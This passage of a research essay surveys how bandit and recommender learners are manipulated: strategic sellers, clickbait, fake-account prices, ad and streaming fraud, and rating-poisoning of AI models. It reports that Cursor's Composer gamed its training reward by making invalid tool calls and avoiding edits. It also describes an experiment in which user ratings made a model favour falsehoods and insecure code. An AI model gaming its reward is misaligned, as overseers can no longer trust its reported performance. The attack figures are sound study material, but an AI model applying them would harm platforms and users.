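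These calculations, like Zeng and colleagues' attacks, assume a learner that accepts every valid record. Their model has no filtering or auditing and does not distinguish between users. It also leaves out collaborative filtering, in which a site bases recommendations on the behaviour of similar users. On such a site, a fake account might mainly influence what people with similar histories see. If an operator counted only one vote per account, the attacker would need 1,501 accounts for the 1,501 fake non-clicks.

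## What can sellers and creators do who control only their own item?

Anyone who sells through a marketplace or posts on a video site owns one of the arms and gains when the learner picks it. Owners are probably the most common manipulators, because they have an obvious motive and don't need to break into the system or create fake accounts. For example, a restaurant that wants better ratings can hand out free desserts.

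Owners have a narrow version of the five powers. They see how customers respond to their own item, but usually not to anyone else's. They can change a customer's experience before the rating is recorded, but they can't rewrite the record afterward. They can do this only in rounds when the learner picks their item, and they can't raise a dessert's rating above five stars. The learner receives the improved rating before updating, and there is no forged record to find, because a real customer gave the five stars. Owners mainly lack a way to lower a competitor's rewards, which is how the 2018 attack works.

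### Buying better rewards

Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, gave each owner a budget. Whenever the learner picks arm i, its owner can change the reward by any amount, as long as the changes add up to no more than Bᵢ over the whole run. The owner wants as many picks as possible. If the learner uses UCB, the expected number of times it picks an inferior arm is at most

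max( 3Bᵢ/Δᵢ , 81σ² ln T/Δᵢ² ) + 3

where Δᵢ is the gap between that arm's true average reward and the best arm's. Each pick costs the learner Δᵢ, so the regret from that arm is at most about 3Bᵢ or a term that grows as log T, whichever is larger. Epsilon-greedy with shrinking exploration and Thompson sampling have similar bounds. These hold for any strategy, even if one person controls all the inferior arms.

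The two-ad example shows why the loss grows in proportion to the budget. Suppose the target ad's owner pays people to click on it, and the learner compares plain averages. Each paid click keeps the target level with the competitor for about 33 more showings, during which the server loses about one genuine click, so the owner has to buy roughly one click for every click the server loses. The 2018 attacker gets far more from each change, because suppressing a competitor's rewards has a longer-lasting effect than promoting the target's.

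Feng and colleagues also showed that under UCB, an owner does best to spend the whole budget the first time the learner picks the arm, whatever the other owners do. If rewards have a maximum, the owner should raise every reward to that maximum until the budget runs out. They proved that such spending increases the learner's regret in proportion to the total budget, so the upper bounds on regret can't be improved by much. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with three arms, regret rose roughly in line with the budget for all three algorithms.

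The guarantee is weak when click rates are low. With σ at 0.5 and a gap of 0.03, the UCB formula gives an upper limit of about 7,800 lost clicks over 100,000 rounds, even if the owner spends nothing. Showing the target every time would lose only 3,000. The formula's limit falls below the loss from that strategy only after about 283,000 rounds.

### Keeping part of the reward

Feng and colleagues assume that nobody lowers the best arm's rewards, because its owner wants it to be picked. But an owner who cares about profit may lower them. For example, a seller who offers buyers smaller discounts earns more on each sale, but gives them less reason to come back.

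*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off. When the learner picks an arm, the arm's owner receives a private reward between 0 and 1, passes some of it to the learner, and keeps the rest. The learner sees only what it receives. Each owner tries to maximise the total they keep.

Suppose one seller's reward is always 1 and the other's is always 0.8, and the learner runs Exp3. If they compete, the stronger seller passes on slightly more than 0.8 to the learner, gets picked in nearly every round and keeps about 0.2 each time, while the weaker seller gets nothing. If both pass on nothing, the learner picks them about equally often. The stronger seller then averages 0.5 per round and the weaker one 0.4, so both are better off and the learner earns nothing.

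Braverman and colleagues proved that owners can collude to withhold rewards from any learner that, like Exp3, has low regret in the adversarial setting. The collusion is an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that no owner can gain much by changing strategy alone. If owners can see what the others pass on, each can threaten to pass on everything as soon as a rival passes on anything. In one such case, the learner earns nothing.

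Collusion is harder if owners see only which arm the learner picks. They have to keep the picks evenly divided, so an owner who is falling behind passes on a tiny amount of its reward to attract the learner. An owner who falls too far behind starts passing on everything. The learner's total earnings still grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For more than two owners, the proof requires the gap between the best and second-best arms' averages to be at most 1/K of the best arm's average, where K is the number of arms. With ten owners, that is 10%.

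These theorems show that a bad outcome is possible, but they don't show that sellers would find it. In the harder version, each owner also has to work out how likely the learner is to pick each arm next. A platform can also change the rules. Braverman and colleagues designed a mechanism in which each owner reports their average reward and gets extra picks later for reporting honestly. The learner then keeps picking the arm with the highest average as long as its owner passes on the second-highest average every round. In the example, the learner would earn about 0.8 per round, and no mechanism can guarantee more than the second-best average in every case.

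*Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies owners who can hide a sale but can't invent one. Its algorithm drops arms that report poor results and pays a bonus at the end, which makes honest reporting each owner's best strategy. Over T rounds, the algorithm's shortfall against the second-best average grows as log T when the gaps between arms are fixed. The earlier mechanism's shortfall could grow as T^(2/3) under the same restriction on owners. That restriction doesn't fit purchase reports from browsers, because an advertiser can invent those.

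Mechanisms like these rely on owners acting in their own interest, but some won't. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) presents algorithms that reward good performance and still guarantee a certain total reward when owners behave irrationally.

### Misleading titles

A creator can win more clicks with a title that promises more than the video delivers. The clicks are real, so the creator hasn't forged any rewards, but the rewards no longer measure what the platform wants.

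In the two-ad example, suppose 1,000 showings of the competitor lead to 50 clicks and five purchases, and 1,000 showings of the target lead to 20 clicks and two purchases. The target's owner then writes a misleading headline that triples its clicks to 60 without adding any purchases. A learner that uses clicks as its reward now shows the target more often, and the shop loses three purchases for every 1,000 times the target replaces the competitor. The owner doesn't have to pay for each extra click, so the attack can continue for as long as the headline misleads people. The loss can therefore grow in proportion to T. Feng and colleagues' theorem rules out such growth when the attacker has a limited budget.

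Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, called this problem the strategic click-bandit. Each owner chooses a click rate s at the start, while the item's value after a click, μ, is fixed. Owners want clicks. The platform wants clicks on good items, but also wants the click rate to match the item's value. One formula for what it gains from a showing is

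sμ − λ(s − μ)²

where λ sets the penalty for a mismatch. With λ at 5 and an item worth 0.8, the platform would like a click rate of 0.88, which gives it 0.672 per showing. If the owner pushes the click rate to 1, the platform gets 0.6.

Owners can exaggerate even when the learner knows every item's value. If the learner always picks the most valuable item, that item's owner can exaggerate without risk, and regret grows in proportion to T. If the learner also takes click rates into account, the best item's owner can still exaggerate until the item is barely better for the platform than the runner-up.

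Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-S, picks items by an optimistic estimate of their value after a click. To deter manipulation, it permanently drops an item once the data show with high confidence that its click rate doesn't fit that value. In every Nash equilibrium, regret grows roughly as √(KT), and no mechanism can do much better in the worst case.

In the simulation, four owners adjusted their click rates after each of 20 runs of 50,000 rounds. Under ordinary UCB, all four stayed close to the maximum. Under UCB-S, the owner of the best item settled near the rate the platform wanted, while owners of weaker items exaggerated more because they had less to lose. The threat works only if the platform can measure value after the click and the owner can't inflate that measure too. The model also fixes each click rate for a whole run, so it doesn't cover an owner who starts honestly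 and changes the title later.

Some creators adapt to what they think the algorithm favours. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, a 2026 study of how creators moderate comments, cites earlier research in which creators who believed that algorithms favour provocative material turned to clickbait.

A title can help a new video before anyone clicks, because many platforms use it to predict how the video will do. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, changed only the covers, titles and hashtags of new videos, then put them through a simulation of a platform's video compression. With one common image-and-text model, the edits moved a video up past 32% of the catalogue for viewers with no connection to its subject. Random words achieved most of that gain. The simulated creator could test up to 200 versions against the ranking model, which real creators can rarely do. But edits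 chosen on a substitute model still gained 24 percentage points. Ranking new videos mainly by their footage cut the gain by 81%.

### Copies of the same item

An owner can also list the same item several times. UCB gives each new listing its own uncertainty bonus, so the item gets tried more often than it would with a single listing.

Suppose the ad server starts with no data and plans 100,000 showings, using the UCB formula from Slivkins's textbook. If each ad's average stays at its true click rate, one listing of the target gets about 11% of the showings, and nine identical listings together get about 66%. The extra listings raise the server's loss from about 325 clicks to nearly 2,000, even though every recorded reward is accurate.

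Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) proved in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* that under a standard version of UCB, an owner can always gain by adding more copies, whatever the other owners do. With enough copies, regret grows in proportion to T. Their remedy, H-UCB, first picks an owner using the pooled results of all that owner's listings, then picks one of those listings, so nine copies of the target would share the exploration that one listing gets. If every owner knows their best item and lists only that one, H-UCB's regret grows as log T.

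Some owners may copy their items anyway, so Shin and colleagues also designed a version that samples a limited number of listings from each owner. Its regret grows as √T log T, provided that each owner's best item makes up a reasonable share of their listings. Both versions rely on the platform being able to identify each item's owner. The researchers argue that accounts are harder to copy than items, because opening one may require a bank account or an official identity number.

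*Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2023) showed that owners may still gain by copying items under H-UCB when they don't know which of their items is best, as is usual for videos nobody has watched yet. Its replacement for H-UCB tries every item a fixed number of times before committing to a choice, so early results can't change how much exploration each copy gets.

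### How far does the limit on self-promotion reach?

The reassuring result for self-promotion holds only if manipulation costs the seller something. Discounts cost money, but a new title or another listing costs almost nothing. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) sets no budget limit for owners who misdescribe their items, and points out that guarantees based on an attacker's budget are then meaningless.

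Even a small amount of manipulation can have a large effect if the platform makes a one-time decision. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) analyses platforms that give newcomers a short test and promote those who pass. Suppose a platform shows each new ad 100 times and promotes it if it gets at least five clicks. An ad with a true click rate of 2% passes about 5% of the time. If three of the 100 viewers are the owner's friends and all three click, it passes about 58% of the time. A learner that keeps updating would soon correct the mistake, but if passing guarantees thousands of showings, the ad gets all of them. Nguyen's model leaves out this manipulation because it assumes that the platform measures engagement accurately.

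Owners may also be able to hurt a rival without changing the rival's rewards. *MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a hiring platform that can hold only a limited number of interviews. Applicants describe themselves, and the platform tries to learn which qualities predict a good interview. An efficient algorithm focuses on the applicants whose profiles should make their interviews most informative. Weaker applicants can coordinate false profiles so that the best applicant's profile appears to add nothing new, and the algorithm never interviews that person. Li and Zhong's remedy interviews all remaining applicants equally often in each stage and drops those whose results don't match their profiles.

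The simplest way for an owner to attack a rival is to pose as a customer. In the earlier restaurant example, the owner of the lower-rated restaurant could post fake one-star reviews of its rival. Feng and colleagues' limit would no longer apply, because the owner would be lowering the best arm's rewards.

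## How much fake feedback can real manipulators produce, and what has it achieved?

A restaurant owner who wants to post fake one-star reviews of a rival needs accounts to post them from. Sellers openly offer such accounts, along with ready-made likes, views and comments, and prosecutors have documented schemes that produced fake activity by the billion. But a platform can record a fake click, and even pay for it, without its recommendation algorithm ever using it. Most of the public evidence shows only that fake activity was recorded or paid for, not that it changed a learner's choices.

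### What a fake account costs

Many platforms send new users a code by text message, so each fake account needs a phone number. Sellers run banks of thousands of SIM cards, receive the codes and resell them. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025, tracks what they charge for codes for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives a global average of $0.10 per verification for X and Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

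If the ad server in the two-ad example counted only one vote per account, an attacker would need 1,501 verified accounts to push the competitor below the target. Verifying them would cost about $390 at the American price and about $7,400 at the Japanese price. Lifting the target above the competitor would take 32 accounts, which would cost about $8 to verify at the American price.

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large seller worked 21% of the time and those from another more than 90%. A buyer who had to pay for failed attempts would pay the first seller for almost five attempts, on average, to get one verified account. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identify them as business lines, and many platforms now block them. Numbers from physical SIM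 cards look like any other customer's.

### What fake engagement costs, and how long it lasts

Buyers can also order engagement directly, without buying accounts. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) report the latest in a series of tests by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Between September and November 2025, the researchers published 126 posts from 28 fake accounts of their own, bought engagement for the posts from commercial sellers, and tracked what seven platforms removed. The sellers used 30,011 accounts to deliver about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views.

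The researchers put the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. That average is rough, because they also give €252 as the cost of a separate test on advertisements, whose two parts add up to €251. Views alone are far cheaper, at €10 for 156,000 on X.

The researchers did not buy clicks on ads. If these also cost a quarter of a cent each, the 32 clicks that put the target ahead would cost 8 cents, and the 3,158 that keep it ahead for 100,000 showings would cost about €8. At 5 cents each, the price of a fake comment in a 2022 study that the University of Cambridge cites, the 3,158 clicks would cost about €158. The cheapest mixed attack on UCB would cost about €12 for its 4,800 fake clicks at a quarter of a cent each, and less than €1 for its 4,100 fake non-clicks at X's price for views.

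Those sums are for a fake visitor who can choose which ad to see. If the server chooses the ad, the roughly 1,300 fake visits in the earlier example, where 5% of traffic is fake, would cost a little over €3.

The platforms differed widely in how much they removed:

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
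| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. On average, the platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. They often left an account's activity in place after deleting the account, especially on VKontakte, a Russian social network. When the researchers submitted user reports on a sample of the remaining accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of those reported.

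A buyer can allow for these losses by ordering more. If fake clicks disappeared at the rate seen on X, an attacker who wanted 3,158 to remain would order about 7,300 and pay about €19.

Removal can also come too late to protect a learner. About three-quarters of the ordered engagement arrived within 72 hours, and MSN's learner could act on a click about 15 minutes after the visit. Deleting a fake like three weeks later corrects the public count but does not by itself undo what a learner has already learned from it. A platform might also leave a fake like on display but exclude it from training, which the NATO test could not detect because it measured only what outsiders could see.

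Ads seem to be harder to manipulate than ordinary posts on some platforms. The researchers also bought fake comments for ads. After 72 hours, Instagram had more than three times the number they had ordered, X had about a quarter, YouTube had about a fifth, Facebook had less than 1%, and TikTok had none. An attacker who has to get clicks past an advertising platform's checks may therefore have to pay more than the prices above.

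### Bots that watch and click on ads

Advertisers pay websites for views and clicks, so someone who controls both a website and its visitors can collect the money without an audience. Aleksandr Zhukov ran such a scheme, known as Methbot, from September 2014 to December 2016. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, other advertising networks paid Zhukov's company to place ads on websites. The company instead used more than 2,000 rented servers to load the ads on blank pages, and reported that they had appeared on the sites of more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*.

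The programs on these servers imitated people. They reported nonexistent screens and mice, scrolled down pages, clicked a random number of times, stopped videos midway, got past captchas and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. Visits from a data centre look suspicious, so Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of major internet providers, which made the servers look like home computers. Companies paid more than $7 million for ads that nobody saw. A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

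Another scheme, known as 3ve, used real home computers. In *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (2018), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleged that 3ve's operators had access to more than 1.7 million malware-infected computers and loaded ads on them in hidden browsers without the owners noticing. It also alleged that the operators checked whether cybersecurity companies had flagged a particular computer, and that the scheme caused more than $29 million in losses. Two defendants later pleaded guilty, according to CyberScoop's *Aleksandr Zhukov, self-described ‘king of fraud,’ is sentenced to 10 years*.

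The 3ve operators had malware on so many devices that they could in principle have overwritten a great many real clicks. Instead, they opened their own browsers and added new views, so this was fake-data injection on a very large scale, disguised as traffic from real homes.

*Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (Abel, Agnese and colleagues, 2025) describes BADBOX 2.0, a later and larger botnet that infected more than a million cheap Android devices such as TV boxes, tablets and projectors. Some arrived with the malware already installed, some downloaded it when first switched on, and others caught it from apps in unofficial stores. The infected devices showed hidden ads, opened game websites in hidden windows, and visited low-quality sites to click on the ads there. At its peak, the hidden-ads scheme sent out 5 billion requests a week for advertisers to bid on ad space (GBHackers, 2025),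 though some of these would not have led to a paid view.

The researchers work for HUMAN, which sells protection against ad fraud and so has an interest in describing large threats. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave an even higher figure in its preliminary injunction in *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), which describes a botnet of over ten million devices.

A network like BADBOX 2.0 can also supply other manipulators. The BADBOX 2.0 operators sold access to the infected devices' internet connections, so a customer's traffic appeared to come from an ordinary household, and one group used the devices to create accounts automatically. The network has been hard to take down. Its operators rebuilt it after an earlier version was exposed in 2023, and HUMAN and Google describe their action against it as a partial disruption.

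All three schemes generated fake views, and advertisers paid for them in at least the Methbot case. The prosecutors did not say what any bidding algorithm learned. An algorithm that buys space wherever people seem to watch would tend to send more money to Methbot's pages. The advertisers kept paying for two years, but they might have done the same under fixed contracts.

### Songs with no listeners

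Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, made millions of dollars from fake streams of songs that hardly anyone heard. A streaming service usually puts a share of its revenue into a royalty pool and pays each song in proportion to its streams, so fake streams take money from other musicians.

The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), gives figures from one of Smith's emails. In October 2017 he had 1,040 accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per stream, they would bring in about $3,300 a day, or about $95 a month per account, far more than a place on a family plan costs. Smith later ran as many as 10,000 accounts and paid people to type in the registrations.

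The streaming needed only small programs that pressed play in browser tabs on rented computers. From 2020 to 2023, Smith put $1.3 million into debit cards to pay for the accounts and promote the scheme. According to an email from February 2024, the scheme had generated more than 4 billion streams since 2019. If the $1.3 million paid for most of them, each stream cost about a thirtieth of a cent, excluding computers and labour.

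Smith's main difficulty was getting enough songs to spread the plays thinly, since a sudden burst of streams on one song attracts attention. In December 2018, Smith wrote that to get around the services' anti-fraud policies, "We need to get a TON of songs fast." The head of an AI music company supplied hundreds of thousands. Across 200,000 songs, 4 billion streams would be 20,000 per song, or about 11 a day over five years.

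Several companies noticed early on. A distributor warned Smith about one song in March 2018 and planned to withdraw Smith's releases that October, after several services had reported abuse. An unnamed streaming service concluded in March 2019 that Smith had committed fraud. Smith denied everything and continued elsewhere. The collective that pays songwriters' streaming royalties did not stop payments until March or April 2023. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) reports that in April 2023 YouTube Music still counted about 81 million streams of Smith's songs from family plans, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's whole catalogue.

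Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. In October a judge sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison and ordered the forfeiture of $8,091,843.64, according to NDTV's *10,000 Bot Accounts, AI Songs*. The proceeds alleged in the indictment were more than $10 million.

The scheme did not depend on a recommendation algorithm, because Smith's own accounts played the songs and the plays earned royalties. Hiding the fraud would also have made it harder to steer a learner. An attacker who wants a learner to choose one target arm must concentrate the fake feedback on it, but Smith had to spread his fake plays across songs. At 11 fake plays a day, a song would hardly stand out to a recommender, and enough plays to make it stand out would have alerted the fraud detectors.

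### Reviews from real buyers

Sellers on Amazon can buy fake reviews that are much harder to recognise. They recruit shoppers in private Facebook groups. The shopper orders the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back. The account, the purchase and the delivery are all real, so a check that rejects reviews without a purchase would let these reviews through.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) collected data from these groups and followed the products on Amazon. The products' average ratings and numbers of reviews rose significantly but temporarily while the sellers were recruiting reviewers. When the recruiting stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

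The researchers also used a temporary change in Amazon's enforcement to separate the effect of the reviews from that of other things a seller might do at the same time, such as advertising, and found that the reviews had a large effect on sales. This goes further than the click-fraud cases, because the fakes changed what genuine customers did. It's unclear from this result whether sales rose because shoppers trusted the higher rating, because Amazon showed the product to more people, or both. More sales also produce more genuine feedback, so a learner could come to favour the product even if it ignored the fake reviews.

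### What gets past the filters

Platforms keep the details of their filters secret, but fraudsters' precautions give a good idea of what the filters look for. Methbot's operators disguised their type of internet address, browser and mouse movements. Smith's accounts used cards in different names and connected through different private networks, because thousands of listeners in one house would look odd. The SIM sellers try to supply numbers that do not look like business lines. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend looking at patterns across accounts, such as their timing and their connections to one another, since a single fake account can look normal.

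The effect of fake streams on a learner also depends on what the platform does after detecting them. Spotify's *Artificial Streaming* sets out a policy under which a detected fake stream earns no royalties, does not count towards public totals or charts, and does not "positively influence recommendation algorithms". The last rule would prevent that stream from influencing the learner, provided that Spotify detects it before the learner updates or later removes its effect, but the policy does not cover streams that go undetected.

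It is hard for a company to tell how many fakes it misses, because a fake it never recognised looks like a genuine record in its data. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify*, the company said that Smith had earned only about $60,000 from its service, or 0.6% of the $10 million in the indictment, although Spotify typically accounts for about half of all streams. That would be an impressive result for Spotify's detection, but the figure is the company's own, and Smith may have moved most of the bots to other services, where they lasted longer.

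The NATO test avoids this problem because the researchers bought the fake engagement themselves and knew what to look for. Between 43% and 100% of it, depending on the platform, was still visible after four weeks. These are the best available figures for how much gets through, but they cover cheap likes and comments on ordinary posts. They do not apply to ad clicks, which platforms have more reason to check because they bill advertisers for them.

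So far, these schemes have used AI more to produce content and accounts than to produce clicks. Smith used AI to make the songs and simple programs to stream them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that automatically registered accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. It needed little more than purchased phone codes, email addresses and, for two of the platforms, a captcha-solving service. They also cite an analysis by the security company Cyabra that found fake accounts using AI-generated text and images to join real conversations instead of repeating the same message.

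An AI agent that can operate a browser could produce fake feedback that is harder to detect. Methbot's programmers had to write every imitation of human behaviour in advance, and a filter could learn to recognise the result. An agent could read a page, compare products and choose a different route each time. This would add little to a single ad click, because the learner records the same reward of 1 however the visitor arrived. It would help an attacker most on sites that judge a visitor by the whole session. Filtering would also be harder because some agents browse for real customers. To avoid losing their genuine feedback, a shop would have to accept some automated visits and distinguish these agents from those working for manipulators.

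### When fake feedback changed what people saw

The clearest evidence that fake feedback can change a live system's choices comes from researchers who attacked recommenders and then checked the recommendations.

Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, attacked the personal histories that YouTube, Amazon and Google used to decide what to show each user. When the victim opens a certain web page, hidden instructions in it make the browser send requests to the service, for example to view a particular video. Because the browser is logged in to the victim's account, the service adds these requests to the victim's history. This let the researchers make a chosen video, an unpopular product or a low-ranking website more visible to the victim.

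This attacker needs no fake accounts but affects only the people who open the page. Browsers have also restricted the cross-site cookies that such attacks rely on.

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked the list of items that other visitors had also viewed. A fake visitor opens a popular item and then the item the attacker wants to promote, and the service counts the two as visited together. After enough of these visits, the promoted item appears beside the popular one for real users too. The researchers worked out how best to divide a limited number of fake visits among popular items, and showed that the attack worked on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

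In both experiments, outsiders changed what commercial recommenders displayed by submitting fake feedback in a valid form. Both experiments are at least nine years old, and the services have changed a great deal since. Neither tested a bandit algorithm. A recommender that builds its list from pairs of visits does not explore and need not retry competing items to check whether they have improved, so the number of fakes that worked there does not carry over to UCB or Thompson sampling.

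A similar test on today's platforms would have to compare how often they recommend an item with and without the fake feedback. The NATO researchers already buy engagement for matched posts every year or so, but they assess price, speed, removal and the platforms' responses, not how many more real people the platforms then show the posts to.

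## Do AI products that learn from users' reactions give attackers this power?

Some AI companies now retrain their models on users' reactions, so a dishonest user could change the answers everyone else gets. Such a user normally can't set a reward to any value or alter other people's reactions, but can often choose both the question and the rating. In one experiment, a few hundred ratings were enough to shift a model's answers.

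### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. As a programmer types, its Tab model predicts the next change and may display it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on accepted and rejected suggestions. RL, or reinforcement learning, is a method in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn high rewards, and bandit algorithms are a simple case.

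In Jain's illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the suggestion's size.

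Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the reactions for the next training step. It handles 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per step. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Suppose honest users accept a certain kind of suggestion only 10% of the time. A thousand showings then earn a total reward of −150, and training makes such suggestions rarer. An attacker who wants to keep them could accept every one they are shown, but would need 200 fake acceptances to bring the total back to zero, or a sixth of all showings. An attacker who could choose the reward would need only one record with a reward of 150.

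Whether a user could send that record depends on where the system computes the reward. Cursor hasn't published the format of its reports, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of the method. A plug-in in the editor reports "accepted" when the user presses Tab, and "not accepted" if the user makes other edits or waits 10 seconds. A server then turns the report into a reward. The plug-in runs on the user's computer, so the user could modify it to report acceptances that never happened. But the report can only hold true or false, so the user couldn't use it to send a value of 150.

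This gives attackers much less opportunity to manipulate rewards than online advertising, where a shop's page sends the value of the sale from the buyer's browser.

### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Cursor's other learning system trains Composer, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Software on the user's computer turns interactions into signals. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions and distil them into rewards. Cursor then updates the model, tests it for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good.

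Cursor has not published its full reward formula, but part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by how often edits stayed in the user's code, which rose by 2.28%, and how often users sent a dissatisfied reply, which fell by 3.13%. If rewards depend on similar behaviour, a dishonest user could keep bad edits, undo good ones or complain about work that was fine. The user would see exactly what the model did and know their honest reaction before giving a false one.

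The same user could not see or overwrite other people's reactions. Jackson and colleagues say that the training signal is so noisy that the model needs large batches to improve. Large batches also limit how much one account can change the model's overall behaviour. This limit is weaker for rare tasks. If only 50 other people in a batch use a programming library, an attacker with 50 accounts supplies half of the feedback about it.

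The tests before release might not catch such a narrow change. They can show that the model still writes working code, but they would reveal the manipulation only if they covered that library and the attacker's preferred way of using it. Jackson and colleagues describe no checks on whether a user's reactions are honest.

### When the model games its own reward

Cursor has reported reward manipulation by its own model, Composer, rather than by a user. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

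In a second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward formula did not penalise it for code it had not written. Its editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the formula.

In both cases, the users' reactions were genuine, but the rules for turning them into rewards had gaps, and the models learned to exploit those gaps during training without any outside attacker. This behaviour, usually called reward hacking, can also happen without users. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Cursor's warning that training on artificial tasks had made its newer model more prone to it.

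Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done reject bad results that would pass a benchmark, and their complaints alert developers to each attempt. This argument depends on most reactions being honest. A user who forges approval withholds the complaint that would have exposed the problem, and the forged reaction looks the same as a satisfied customer's.

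### Ratings that change what a model tells everyone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what an ordinary user could achieve. The attacker types prompts into a chatbot and gives its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like any other user. The attacker cannot write the answers, but can choose prompts that sometimes make the model state a falsehood, and give the false answers a thumbs-up.

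The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated examples, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then asked the trained model about the same subjects without the attacker's special prompts. They cross-checked their results with another model of the same size.

| What the attacker promoted | Before training, multiple choice | After training, multiple choice | After training, open question |
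|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

The percentages are how often the model chose or produced what the attacker wanted. The insecure code skipped a check that protects a connection to a website. With 200 malicious ratings, it was the only one of the three to carry over to open questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

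For the invented animal and the false news, even 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000 did not change the model's answers to open questions. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so the multiple-choice figures overstate the effect they would see.

The attack worked far better when the researchers inserted 200 examples directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. An attacker limited to prompts and ratings therefore has much less power over the facts a model states, though the limit apparently reduces power over code by less.

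Honest feedback did little to weaken the attack in the multiple-choice test. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share, because they all push the model in the same direction while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects. Honest feedback hinders an ad attacker more, because genuine clicks on the competitor's ad directly counteract the fake non-clicks.

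The result also depends on how the company trains its model. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the figures were much lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions, although the paper calls the two methods' results comparable. The experiments also assume that the company trains directly on users' ratings without removing suspicious ones. Commercial chatbots may have safeguards that the researchers could not test.

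The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only for a loss of general ability would have released the poisoned model.

### What carries over from bandits

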